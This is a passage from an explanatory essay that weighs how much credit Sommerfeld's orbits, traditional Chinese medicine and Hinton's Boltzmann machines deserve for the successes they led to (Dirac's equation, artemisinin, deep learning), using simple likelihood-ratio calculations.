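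In this theory, the wave's angular momentum l is conserved only in combination with the electron's spin, which is half a unit. Their total, j, is either l + ½ or l − ½. *Was Sommerfeld wrong?* (2020) reports that Dirac wanted an equation for the simplest kind of particle, with no spin, and was very surprised by the result.

Charles Galton Darwin and Walter Gordon solved the equation for an electron attracted to a nucleus. The waves that fade at large distances have exactly Sommerfeld's energies, with j + ½ in place of k. Since j is ½, 3/2, 5/2 and so on, j + ½ takes the same values as k.

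| Theory | N in the energy formula | Splitting of hydrogen's second level (per cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld's orbits | n(r) + √(k² − α²Z²) | 0.365 |
| Schrödinger's relativistic waves, no spin | n(r) + ½ + √((l + ½)² − α²Z²) | 0.97 |
| Dirac's waves, with spin | n(r) + √((j + ½)² − α²Z²) | 0.365 |

The middle row also shows how much Glitscher's argument depended on the orbits. If he had used waves without spin, he would have got 0.97 per centimetre from relativity and about 0.78, again four-fifths as much, from Abraham's formulas. Both values would have been far too large, but Abraham's would have been closer to Paschen's. Glitscher was right about relativity, but his argument relied on a false auxiliary assumption.

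### Cancelling errors or shared structure

Heisenberg called the agreement between Sommerfeld's and Dirac's results a miracle, and Schrödinger thought it was a coincidence. Performance Dynamics Research's *The Sommerfeld-Dirac Paradox Reconsidered* (2025) lists six attempts between 1942 and 2004 to explain or dismiss it.

The most common explanation is that Sommerfeld made two mistakes that cancelled out. He left out the electron's wave nature, which adds the halves in the middle row of the table, and its spin, which turns them back into whole numbers. Stefan Keppeler worked this out in detail in 2003, using an approximation between classical and quantum mechanics in which spin can be added or removed.

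Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, compares this with Paul Drude's 1900 theory of metals. Drude's prediction for the ratio of a metal's thermal conductivity to its electrical conductivity was wrong by only a factor of 2. But two of the quantities in his calculation were each wrong by a factor of about 100, and the errors nearly cancelled. Correcting just one of them would have made the prediction about a hundred times too large or too small. Schrödinger had much the same problem when he correctly treated the electron as a wave, because his equation predicted the fine structure much less accurately than Sommerfeld's orbits did.

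Lawrence Biedenharn argued in 1983 that the two derivations correspond in every detail because they share an underlying symmetry, not by luck. To an observer rotating at the right rate, Sommerfeld's turning ellipse seems to stand still, which makes the problem almost the same as the one without relativity. Biedenharn found a matching step in Dirac's theory that removes the spin from the equations in a similar way. As quantum effects become negligible, this step turns into Sommerfeld's.

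Biedenharn also claimed that replacing orbits with waves does not by itself change the answer, and so cannot have cancelled the effect of leaving out spin. But he showed this only for the theory without relativity. With relativity, replacing orbits with waves does change the answer, as Schrödinger's equation shows.

Suslov defends Schrödinger's view that the agreement is a mathematical accident. For hydrogen and several other systems, an approximate rule descended from Sommerfeld's quantum conditions happens to give exactly the right energies, even though most of these systems have different symmetries. This helps explain why such a simple method can be exact. It doesn't explain how Sommerfeld got the right formula without spin, because for fine structure Suslov applies the rule to Dirac's equation, which already includes spin.

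Peter Vickers has changed his mind about whether some truth in Sommerfeld's theory can explain its success. In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* (2010), he thought such an explanation was "almost certainly impossible". He defends one in a later paper, *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, where he argues that the theory succeeded because of its mathematical structure and that much of the rest was not needed.

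One of Vickers's examples is the quantum conditions. Without relativity, adding ½ to the whole number in each condition gives the same energies, so Bohr's levels support the general form of the conditions but not Sommerfeld's exact version. Vickers then argues that the turning of the orbit plays the same role in Sommerfeld's theory as spin does in Dirac's. Sommerfeld and Dirac didn't add these effects separately, since each appeared when the theory was made relativistic. Vickers also doubts Keppeler's cancellation, because nobody can remove spin from Dirac's full equation to see what happens without it.

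This last argument is less convincing, because Schrödinger's equation combines waves and relativity without producing spin. Vickers replies that the equation is not a proper relativistic version of quantum mechanics. However, physicists still use it for particles without spin, so relativity alone does not seem to require the electron's spin.

The structure Vickers points to explains why all three formulas look so similar. But Schrödinger's failed formula has nearly the same structure, and differs from the successful ones by having half-integers where they have whole numbers. Sommerfeld got the whole numbers from his orbits, while Dirac got them by combining waves with spin. On this point, the cancellation explanation still looks better.

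### What the match supported before and after 1928

In 1916 the agreement was strong evidence for Sommerfeld's theory. Suppose a physicist thought a false theory was equally likely to predict any splitting from 0 to 1 per centimetre. The chance that its prediction would fall within 0.0045 of Paschen's value would then be 0.009. If the physicist thought a true theory had a 0.9 probability of agreeing that closely, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.009, or 100.

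That figure leaves out the possibility of a different theory with the same formula. Suppose that the physicist had given such theories a tenth of the probability that Sommerfeld was wrong. The probability of a match if Sommerfeld's theory was false would then be:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.009 ≈ 0.098

The likelihood ratio falls from 100 to about 9. After 1928 physicists had another theory that gave the same formula, so the likelihood ratio between that theory and Sommerfeld's was 1.

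Vickers thinks a physicist in 1916 should have become more confident in the orbits, but much more confident in the mathematics. This seems right, although it would have been hard to tell how big the difference should be. Glitscher had shown that the match failed when he replaced relativity with Abraham's theory. Nobody could test the orbits in the same way until there was another theory of the atom to replace them with.

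The agreement was still evidence for relativity after 1928, because Dirac's theory also depended on relativity. Sommerfeld later cited relativity to explain why the two theories gave the same formula. That cannot be the whole reason, because Schrödinger's unsuccessful equation was also relativistic.

Bohr had doubts about the orbits even before Dirac's equation. In January 1926 he wrote to the Swedish physicist Carl Oseen that if the match had been less exact, physicists would not have been "tempted to apply mechanics as crudely as we believed possible". But he added that this mechanical picture had helped them analyse spectra in the way that gradually led to quantum mechanics. So the orbits deserve historical credit for leading to Sommerfeld's formula, and some credit for guiding research. Paschen told Sommerfeld that he would not have found his own results without the theory.

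### Where the two theories differ

When two theories give the same result, testing one against the other requires experiments for which their predictions differ. Sommerfeld's formula gives the energies of the levels, but a spectrum also depends on which jumps the electron makes and how often. The red line of hydrogen comes from jumps between the third level, which has three energies, and the second, which has two. Spectroscopists did not see the six closely spaced lines that would appear if every jump occurred.

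Physicists therefore added rules about which jumps were possible and how bright the lines should be. Vickers cites the historian Helge Kragh, who counted six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926. All six gave the same energies but used different rules for the jumps, and none matched the spectrum completely. Most physicists ignored the discrepancies or explained them away. Heisenberg still wrote in February 1925 that "the hydrogen atom is in good shape".

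Under the usual rule, k had to change by exactly 1, which allowed only three of the six lines. Dirac's theory allows five, and it gives their brightness from the electron's waves, without a separate set of rules. Paschen's success with the energies had therefore hidden a weakness in the orbit theory, and careful measurements of faint lines could have counted against it well before 1928.

The theories also differ in how many states the electron can be in. At the second level, Sommerfeld's theory has one orbit shape for each of the two energies. Dirac's has two kinds of state at the lower energy, one with l = 0 and one with l = 1, because both have j = ½. A magnetic field separates states that otherwise have the same energy, and Sommerfeld's theory never properly explained the resulting patterns that spectroscopists saw.

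In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford used microwaves to compare Dirac's two lower states. His formula gives them exactly the same energy, but the experiment showed that the state with l = 0 was higher by about 0.035 per centimetre, roughly a tenth of the fine-structure splitting. This difference, now called the Lamb shift, comes mainly from the electron's interaction with fluctuations in the electromagnetic field, which occur even in empty space and are not included in Dirac's equation.

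So the formula both theories had produced was only an approximation. Physicists could correct Dirac's theory by adding the effects of the fluctuating field, and they still use his equation as the starting point for calculating hydrogen's energy levels. A similar correction would not have been enough for Sommerfeld's theory, because it had only one orbit where Lamb and Retherford had found two states.

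## Artemisinin and traditional Chinese medicine

Traditional Chinese medicine is a much larger framework than Sommerfeld's theory of the atom, which rested on a few assumptions. Physicians and herbalists built it up over more than two thousand years, and it includes lists of remedies, instructions for preparing them, and a theory of why people fall ill. In 1971 Tu Youyou, a pharmaceutical researcher in Beijing, used the remedies and the instructions to find a plant extract that kills malaria parasites. Its active ingredient, artemisinin, became the basis of the standard treatment for malaria. Tu won half of the 2015 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, and people disagreed about whether the prize vindicated traditional medicine.

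### Project 523

Single-celled parasites cause malaria, and mosquitoes carry them from person to person. In the 1960s, parasites resistant to chloroquine, the main drug, spread through South-East Asia and disabled many soldiers in the Vietnam War. North Vietnam asked China for help. Chinese officials met in secret on 23 May 1967 to organise a search for new treatments and named it Project 523 after the date. Over 500 scientists took part.

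Chinese researchers looking for a malaria drug first screened several thousand compounds without success. In 1969 their project turned to Tu Youyou's institute, which specialised in Chinese medicines. Tu had a degree in pharmacy and had studied traditional medicine for two and a half years. In her Nobel lecture, *Artemisinin* (2015), she describes collecting over 2,000 herbal, animal and mineral prescriptions from old books, folk recipes and practitioners, then narrowing them down to 640. In *The discovery of artemisinin (qinghaosu) and gifts from Chinese medicine* (2011), she reports that her group then tested more than 380 extracts from about 200 herbs on mice with malaria.

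The early results were poor. The group gave up on a plant compound called dichroine because of its side effects. Yan's *Discovering an Antimalarial Drug in Mao's China* reports that pepper, a folk remedy for malaria, eased some symptoms but did not stop the parasites. Another candidate was qinghao, a name that herbalists gave to several related plants, including sweet wormwood (*Artemisia annua*). The Nobel Prize's *Avermectin and Artemisinin* (2015) notes that sweet wormwood stood out because it appeared in several hundred recipes. The group's first qinghao extract worked fairly well, but later ones inhibited the parasites by only 12 to 40 percent. Researchers on other teams later told historians that they might have screened qinghao too, without noticing anything special.

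### Ge Hong's recipe

Tu went back to the old books for an explanation. In the fourth century the physician Ge Hong had written a handbook of emergency remedies, including one for the recurring fevers typical of malaria. The patient should soak a handful of qinghao in about 0.4 litres of water, "wring out the juice and drink it all". Herbalists usually boiled their herbs, and Tu's group had been heating theirs. Tu guessed that the heat was destroying the active substance.

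The group switched to ether, which boils at only 35 °C. They also washed the extract with an alkaline solution to remove acidic substances that were toxic and did not kill parasites. On 4 October 1971 they found that sample 191, given by mouth for three days, cleared all the parasites from infected mice. By January 1972 they had the same result in monkeys.

Tu's guess about heat may have been only partly right. Wright, Linley and colleagues (2010), in *Ancient Chinese Methods Are Remarkably Effective for the Preparation of Artemisinin-Rich Extracts*, tried the old recipes on a modern, high-artemisinin variety of sweet wormwood. They also made a herbal tea by pouring boiling water on dried leaves.

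| Preparation | Artemisinin (mg per litre) | Share of the plant's artemisinin extracted | Reduction of parasites in mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soaked for 2 hours and wrung | 45.9 | 4.5% | none |
| Soaked for 12 hours and wrung | 72.6 | 7.3% | none |
| Pounded and squeezed | 293 | 14.9% | 52–96%, depending on dose |
| Tea from dried leaves | 14.5 | 53.8% | not tested |

The tea was weak because it was dilute, but the boiling water had extracted more than half of the artemisinin without destroying it. Chang (2015), in *The discovery of Qinghaosu (artemisinin) as an effective anti-malaria drug*, reports that Tu's group found they had to keep the plant below 60 °C during extraction, yet the finished extract lost almost none of its activity when they boiled it for half an hour. Yan points out that ether had a separate advantage, because artemisinin dissolves well in fatty liquids. Some of the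 improvement may therefore have come from the choice of solvent, which Ge Hong could not have suggested.

Ge Hong's own recipe also may not have worked well. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that an adult weighing 50 kg needs about 100 mg of artemisinin a day. Even if all 0.4 litres were as rich as their best wrung juice, which contained 72.6 mg per litre, the patient would get only about 29 mg. But the juices killed more parasites in the test tube than their artemisinin content could explain, so other substances in the plant may help.

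### From extract to drug

Tu and several colleagues took the extract themselves to check that it was safe. Between August and October 1972 they gave it to 21 patients on the island of Hainan and 9 in Beijing, and all recovered. In November the group isolated the active ingredient, a colourless crystal with the formula C₁₅H₂₂O₅. Chemists at other institutes helped work out its structure using X-rays.

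The molecule contains a peroxide bridge, which is two oxygen atoms bonded together. When Tu's group removed one of these atoms, the compound no longer cleared the parasites, so the bridge is essential to the drug's effect. A change elsewhere in the molecule produced a compound about ten times as potent.

Doctors in China treated 2,099 patients with artemisinin between 1973 and 1978. Chang reports that it worked in all but about ten, who died of other complications. Many relapsed within a month because the body removes the drug quickly, so doctors now combine it with a longer-lasting one. In later trials in patients with severe malaria, artesunate, a drug made from artemisinin, reduced deaths compared with quinine by 35 percent in Asia and by 22.5 percent among African children (White, Hien and Nosten, *A Brief History of Qinghaosu*, 2015). In 2006 the World Health Organization recommended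 artemisinin combinations as the first treatment for the most dangerous type of malaria wherever it occurs.

### Record, method and theory

The tradition Tu drew on has three parts, which can be right or wrong independently. Its *record* is the accumulated experience of which plants seemed to help which complaints. Its *methods* are ways of preparing them, such as Ge Hong's soaking and wringing. Its *theory* explains health by a vital force, qi, and by the balance between yin and yang, opposed qualities associated with cold and heat, among other things. Physicians blamed malaria on harmful vapours invading the body, much as Europeans blamed the "bad air" that gave the disease its name. They classed qinghao as bitter and cold, and used it to clear heat.

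A folk recipe from Jiangsu province, which Tu quotes in her lecture, combines all three. The patient picks qinghao leaves on the day of the Dragon Boat Festival, dries them in the shade and mixes them with an equal amount of powdered cinnamon. On the day of an attack, between 3 and 5 in the morning, the patient takes the powder with warm wine for chills or cold wine for fever. A patient who recovered could not have known whether the leaves, the wine or the date was responsible.

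People can learn which plants help with fevers by trying them, whatever they believe about why the plants work. So a useful record is likely whether or not the theory is true. Suppose that the theory of qi, yin and yang has a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that the record has a 0.7 probability of being useful if the theory is true, and 0.6 if it is false. A search like Tu's finds an excellent drug with probability 0.3 if the record is useful and 0.02 if it is not. Then:

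P(drug given theory) = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.216

P(drug given no theory) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.188

The likelihood ratio for the theory is 0.216 / 0.188, or about 1.15, which raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.11. The ratio for the record is 0.3 / 0.02, or 15, which raises its probability from 0.61 to 0.96. The pattern matches the earlier example of a framework and a hypothesis, except that the framework gains even less here.

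The important assumption is that 0.6 is close to 0.7, and the history of quinine supports it. South Americans first used cinchona bark against fevers without having heard of yin and yang. Europeans adopted it for malaria in the seventeenth century, and French chemists isolated quinine from it in the 1820s.

A supporter of the theory could reply that it helped to create the record, because physicians looked for cold herbs to treat hot diseases. If so, the theory deserves some historical credit. But physicians may also have called qinghao cold because it seemed to bring down fevers, fitting the label to what they already knew. Artemisinin is a single success and cannot settle the question, but one could test many herbs that the old books recommend for fevers to see whether the "cold" ones kill parasites more often than the others.

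Project 523 also tested acupuncture, which is closer to the theory because practitioners traditionally explain it as regulating the flow of qi. The project assigned Li Guoqiao, who taught acupuncture in Guangzhou, to find out whether it worked against malaria. China Daily's *A lifetime searching for cures to end the scourge of malaria* reports that Li infected himself with the disease and found acupuncture ineffective. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since acupuncture might fail against malaria and still work for other conditions. But anyone who counts artemisinin in the theory's favour should also count this result against it.

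### Which plant the books meant

The old books are less precise than the story of Ge Hong suggests, giving few details about which species or which part of the plant to use. Herbalists used at least six species under the name qinghao. Tu's group compared all six and found a useful amount of artemisinin only in *Artemisia annua*. According to White and colleagues, confusion over the plant delayed the project at first.

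*The history of qing hao in the Chinese materia medica* (Hsu, 2006) shows that Chinese scholars had distinguished *Artemisia annua* from its relative *Artemisia apiacea* since at least the eleventh century. They recommended *A. apiacea* for exhaustion from fevers. Hsu writes that this species also contains artemisinin, but Tu's group detected none in their sample. If Tu's group was right, the scholars who had looked most carefully at the plants preferred the one without artemisinin. The historical record had led Tu to a small group of plants, and she needed chemistry to choose among them.

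Herbalists also used qinghao for many other ailments. *Artemisinin Antimalarials* lists lice, wounds, boils and convulsions, and the earliest known text prescribes it for haemorrhoids. If each plant has enough uses, some will be right by luck, as with the many predicted planets beyond Neptune. This objection is weaker for qinghao than for most herbs, because fever was one of its main uses and Ge Hong's remedy was for recurring fevers.

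### One herb in two hundred

Tu's group found one outstanding drug among about 200 herbs, a hit rate of 0.5 percent. During the same war, the US Army's Walter Reed Army Institute of Research screened more than 250,000 compounds over 12 years. Tu says in her lecture that the American programme had found nothing new by 1972, but it did lead to mefloquine, which the US military used for nearly a quarter of a century. If mefloquine counts as its one success, its hit rate was 0.0004 percent, which makes the Chinese search 1,250 times as efficient by that measure.

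The comparison overstates the tradition's advantage, because each herb contains many compounds. If each contained 100 different substances, Tu's group effectively screened 20,000, and the advantage shrinks to a factor of 12.5. Mefloquine is also a synthetic relative of quinine, so the American chemists were indirectly using a traditional remedy too.

A better comparison would be with 200 plants that nobody had ever used for fevers. The figure of 0.02 in the calculation above amounts to assuming that one such plant in 10,000 would yield an excellent malaria drug. If the true figure were one in 1,000, the chance of at least one success among 200 would be:

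1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

The likelihood ratio for the record would then fall from 15 to 0.3 / 0.18, or about 1.7. So artemisinin on its own supports even the record only if drugs like it are very rare among plants. They probably are, since researchers have searched hard for malaria drugs and found few this good, but Tu's results don't give the exact rate.

The other half of the 2015 prize went to Satoshi Ōmura and William Campbell, whose search used no traditional remedies. Ōmura grew several thousand cultures of soil bacteria and picked about 50 that looked promising. Campbell tested these on mice with parasitic worms and found that one produced avermectin, the basis of a drug against river blindness. One success in about 50 is a better rate than Tu's, but Ōmura had already discarded thousands of cultures before Campbell's tests.

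Practitioners had recommended all 640 prescriptions in Tu's collection for malaria, but very few of the herbs her group tested did much against the parasites. This suggests that the record contains a few good leads among many poor ones. However, the tests may have missed some effective herbs. Qinghao looked like a failure until the group changed the solvent and the temperature, and they did not give most of the other herbs the same attention.

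### What the prize was for

Hans Forssberg, a member of the Nobel committee, stressed that "we are not giving a prize to the traditional medicine", according to Medical Xpress' *Toil and trouble in China over Nobel medicine prize* (2015). The award was for scientific work that the tradition had inspired. The committee's chair, Juleen Zierath, told Xinhua (2015) that this inspiration had been important. China's premier, Li Keqiang, called the discovery "a great contribution of TCM [traditional Chinese medicine] to the cause of human health". Tu subtitled her lecture "A Gift from Traditional Chinese Medicine to the World" and quoted Mao Zedong's description of Chinese medicine as "a great treasure-house" that people should explore and improve.

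These statements conflict less than they seem to. Li and Tu were mostly giving historical credit, and the tradition has a strong claim to it. Hsu (2006), in *Reflections on the 'discovery' of the antimalarial qinghao*, argues that success depended crucially on modern scientists taking Ge Hong's text seriously. Without the text, Tu might well have dropped qinghao after the early results, as other teams seem to have done. The tradition also deserves some credit as a guide to finding drugs, because artemisinin is not its only success. In the 1920s, chemists in Beijing isolated ephedrine, which doctors used for asthma, from the herb mahuang. Arsenic, an old Chinese remedy, is now a standard treatment for one type of leukaemia. But Medical Xpress reports that Tu never found another drug like artemisinin despite years of trying.

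The best case for Forssberg's position is that herbalists had Ge Hong's recipe for 1,600 years without learning which species worked, how much a patient needed, or that the disease came from a parasite. Tu's group and their colleagues learned or relied on these facts through chemistry, microscopes, and tests on animals and patients.

Some practitioners did not want the prize to count as a victory for their tradition. Lan Jirui, who runs a private practice in Beijing, said that many feared it would do "more harm than good" by encouraging westernised medicine. The state-run China Daily called talk of a victory "reckless" for a similar reason. Tu has written that Chinese physicians rarely treat a specific disease with a single herb, and usually combine several to suit the patient's overall condition. Artemisinin is one purified compound, and it cleared the parasites in patients whose constitutions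 a traditional physician would have considered quite different. If the theory implies that such a treatment should work poorly, the drug's success is slight evidence against the theory, and the ratio of 1.15 was too high.

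## Boltzmann machines and the revival of deep learning

Machine-learning researchers gave up the Boltzmann machine within a few years of its greatest success, whereas doctors still use the drug that Tu found with the help of an old recipe. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski invented the machine in 1983. They took its mathematics from statistical physics and believed that it showed how the brain learns. Between 2006 and 2012, a simplified version helped persuade other researchers that neural networks with many layers could work. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with the physicist John Hopfield, partly for this machine.

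### How neural networks learn

An artificial *neural network* consists of simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between neurons has a *weight*. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by the connection's weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed formula, its *activation function*, to get its output. In a feedforward network, the neurons form layers. A picture enters the first layer as a list of pixel values, the hidden layers in the middle transform it, and the last layer gives an answer such as "rabbit". A *deep* network has several hidden layers.

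*Training* means adjusting the weights, which usually start out random, until the network gives good answers. It usually requires *labelled* data, such as pictures that people have already identified, and a measure of the network's error. *Backpropagation* calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, using the chain rule from calculus and working backwards from the last layer. These rates of change form the *gradient*. The computer then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for many examples. The *learning rate* controls the size of each step.

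### Energy, waking and sleeping

In 1982 Hopfield described a network without layers, in which each neuron is either on (1) or off (0). He gave every pattern of neurons an energy:

E = −Σ w(ij) s(i) s(j)

Here s(i) and s(j) are the states of two neurons, w(ij) is the weight between them, and the sum covers every pair. Physicists often use the same formula for magnetic materials, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024).

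Suppose the weight between neurons A and B is 3, the weight between B and C is also 3, and the weight between A and C is −1. The energy is minus the sum of the weights between neurons that are on, so it is −5 with all three on and −3 if C is off. In Hopfield's network, a neuron changes only if this lowers the energy, so C turns on. The network eventually settles into a low-energy pattern. Hopfield proposed storing memories as such patterns, because a network that starts with part of a memory will fill in the rest.

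Hinton and Sejnowski made the changes partly random, so that the network could escape from a poor pattern. After enough updates it reaches *thermal equilibrium*, in which the neurons keep changing but the probability of each pattern stays the same. These probabilities follow a formula from Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century work on gases:

P(pattern) ∝ e^(−E/T)

T is an artificial temperature. If T is 1, the pattern with all three neurons on is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the one with only C off. So when A and B are on, C is on about 88 percent of the time.

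Some of the neurons are visible, meaning they hold the data, and the rest are hidden. *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton's 2024 Nobel lecture, uses the example of a line drawing of a cube. The visible neurons represent lines on the page, and the hidden ones represent edges in space. The aim is for sensible interpretations of the drawing to have low energy.

Training has two phases. In the "wake" phase, the computer fixes the visible neurons to match a real example and updates the hidden ones until they reach equilibrium. In the "sleep" phase it updates all the neurons, so the network produces patterns of its own, which Hinton compares to dreams. The change in each weight is:

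Δw(ij) = ε × [⟨s(i)s(j)⟩ awake − ⟨s(i)s(j)⟩ asleep]

Here ε is the learning rate, and each term in angle brackets is the fraction of time both neurons are on. If two neurons are on together 60 percent of the time awake and 40 percent asleep, a learning rate of 0.1 raises their weight by 0.02. The rule lowers the energy of patterns that occur with real data and raises the energy of patterns the network generates on its own. When the two fractions are equal for every pair, the weights stop changing.

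Each change depends only on the two neurons that the weight connects. Backpropagation needs a separate backward pass carrying a different kind of signal, which Hinton thinks is implausible in a brain. He recalled in the lecture that he and Sejnowski were "completely convinced it must be how the brain works", and they expected to win the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

The machine was far too slow. A network of 100 neurons has about 10^30 possible patterns, so nobody can calculate the averages exactly. The computer has to estimate them by running the network to equilibrium in both phases, and repeat this after every change to the weights. The network also takes longer to reach equilibrium as the weights grow.

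### Training one layer at a time

A *restricted* Boltzmann machine has connections only between visible and hidden neurons. When the visible neurons are fixed, the hidden ones cannot affect one another, so a single update brings them to equilibrium. The sleep phase would still take many updates, but Hinton found a shortcut called *contrastive divergence*. The computer sets the visible neurons to a real example, updates the hidden neurons, uses them to update the visible ones, and updates the hidden ones once more. It uses this slightly altered copy of the example in place of a dream. This only approximates the original rule, but it works well in practice.

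Hinton and his colleagues used these machines to prepare deep networks for backpropagation. The gradient often shrinks as backpropagation works backwards. If it fell to a quarter of its size at each layer, then after five layers it would be about a thousandth as large, and the earliest layers would hardly learn. The new method, published in 2006, had three steps:

1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine on unlabelled data, such as images without their names.
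2. Treat the states of its hidden neurons as data for a second machine, and continue in this way for as many layers as needed.
3. Use the resulting weights as the starting point for a feedforward network, add an output layer, and train the whole network on labelled data with backpropagation.

The first two steps are called *pretraining*. Hinton says pretraining made backpropagation faster, because it began with useful weights, and reduced the number of labelled examples the network needed, because it had already learned most of its features without labels.

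Graham Taylor, a former student of Hinton's, told Physics Today that pretraining was "kind of a hacky thing" but that its success caused great excitement (*Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots*, 2024). Researchers could now train networks with five, six or seven layers, and they began to call the field deep learning.

The strongest early results were in speech recognition. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that pretrained networks were better than existing methods at recognising fragments of speech sounds. Other students took the technique to leading speech groups, and in 2012 Google began using it on Android phones. These successes were good evidence that deep networks could be useful, but weaker evidence that they needed pretraining, because the new systems differed from the older ones in many other ways.

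### Deep networks without pretraining

A direct challenge came from a group in Switzerland that included Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether ordinary backpropagation failed in deep networks or just needed more computing time. They trained five networks, with two to nine hidden layers, from small random weights on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games, ran the training about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The group also rotated, stretched and bent the 60,000 training images so that the networks rarely saw the same image twice.

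The best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35 percent. Training took nearly five days and would have taken about half a year on an ordinary processor.

| Network tested on MNIST | Pretraining without labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 2003 | No | 0.40% |
| Convolutional network, 2006 | Yes | 0.39% |
| Plain network, 2007 | Yes | 1% |
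| Plain network, 2010 (Cireşan and colleagues) | No | 0.35% |
| Several plain networks combined, 2011 | No | 0.31% |

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. Pretraining one of these had improved the record by a single digit in 10,000. The pretrained plain network did much worse, but its designers had not used altered images, so the comparison is unfair. The last row comes from *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011). The 2010 result beat the previous record by four digits, which could easily be luck, but it did show that a network with many layers could learn well from a random start.

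MNIST is a fairly easy test, and many researchers changed their minds only in 2012, when AlexNet won a contest to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with new comments. The network had eight layers and 60 million weights. The contest counted an answer as correct if it was among an entry's first five guesses, and AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

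That figure comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Two of them had first trained on a larger set of photographs, also labelled. The other five had no pretraining and together scored 16.4 percent, so pretraining explains little of the lead. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they had left out pretraining on unlabelled data "to simplify our experiments", although they expected it to help.

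Several changes had made it possible to do without. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, whereas earlier collections had tens of thousands. Two GPUs completed the training in under a week. Researchers also learned to choose the size of the random starting weights so that signals neither faded nor grew too much between layers. Finally, AlexNet used a simpler activation function:

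f(x) = max(0, x)

Older functions flatten out for large inputs, so their slopes approach zero and the gradient shrinks. The new function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), has a slope of 1 for every positive input. In one test, a network with ReLUs reached the same training error six times as fast as one with an older function. Krizhevsky and colleagues took the name from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton on improving restricted Boltzmann machines, so research on these machines contributed to a method that made them unnecessary.

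The failures of the 1980s and 1990s had suggested that deep networks could not learn if they started from random weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues later wrote that this conclusion was incorrect and that the networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power. Pretraining worked in 2006 partly because both were still scarce.

In the Nobel lecture, Hinton called restricted Boltzmann machines "historical enzymes" because they helped researchers move to deep learning, which then no longer needed them. The comparison also fits because an enzyme speeds up a reaction without changing its outcome. Cireşan and colleagues reached deep learning without Boltzmann machines, which suggests that it would have arrived anyway. Taylor calls this "arguable", because the excitement about pretraining attracted students and new ideas to the field. Even Schmidhuber, who often disputes the credit given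 to Hinton, writes in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) that the 2006 work "helped to arouse interest in deep NN".

### Physics, the brain and unlabelled data

Statistical physics deserves historical credit for the Boltzmann machine, since Hinton and Sejnowski took their energy function and the idea of equilibrium from it. But the learning rule also follows from ordinary statistics. For a network with no hidden neurons and T = 1, the logarithm of a pattern's probability is:

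log P = Σ w(ij) s(i) s(j) − log Z

Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all patterns, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If w(ij) rises slightly, −E changes at the rate s(i)s(j), and log Z changes at the rate of the average of s(i)s(j) over the network's own patterns. The difference between these rates, averaged over the data, is Hinton and Sejnowski's rule. A statistician could have derived it by maximizing the probability of the data, without thinking about gases.

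Pretraining didn't depend on the physics either. Yoshua Bengio's group found in 2006 that autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their own input, could replace the Boltzmann machines with only a small loss of accuracy. The success of pretraining also gave no new evidence for statistical physics as a theory of matter, which was already undisputed.

Hinton and Sejnowski's theory of the brain was a hypothesis that evidence could have supported. But Google's speech recogniser would have worked just as well if the brain learned in a different way, so the likelihood ratio its success provides for the theory is about 1. The recogniser's final training also relied on backpropagation, which Hinton thought the brain could not use.

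The original machine did remove one objection to the theory. The University of Edinburgh's *Professor Geoffrey Hinton Distinguished Lecture on Boltzmann Machines* explains that the machine proved a network with hidden neurons could learn from local information alone, which most researchers had thought impossible. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the brain learns this way, but the proof dates from the 1980s and does not depend on the later successes. Hinton is still optimistic that the brain will turn out to unlearn things during sleep. He could be right, but the evidence would have to come from studying brains.

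The idea of learning from unlabelled data first has done better. It is appealing because labels contain little information. Choosing one of a thousand categories gives about 10 bits, so AlexNet's 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits for setting 60 million weights. The images contain far more. But AlexNet succeeded without unlabelled pretraining, which counted against the strong claim that deep networks need it, and for a few years the idea seemed much less important.

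Language models later revived the idea of training first on unlabeled data. As Ludlow describes in *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…*, developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then refine it with examples and ratings from people. Nobody has to label the writing, because the text itself contains the right answers. The order is the same as in 2006, but developers now train all the layers together by backpropagation, without Boltzmann machines. Language models are therefore strong evidence for the general idea but no evidence for the use of Boltzmann machines, which made it popular.

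Krizhevsky and colleagues had written in 2012 that unlabelled pretraining should help, especially if networks grew much larger without a matching increase in labelled data. Language models fit that description well, and nobody could have adjusted the remark to suit them. But the idea also had a source outside Hinton's group. In 1991 Schmidhuber had trained a stack of networks, one level at a time, to predict their next input. This training used no labels or statistical physics, and its task was closer to a language model's than a Boltzmann machine's is.

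### The 2024 physics prize

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Hopfield and Hinton the prize "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Its announcement, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), also calls the methods they built with the help of physics "the foundation of today's powerful machine learning".

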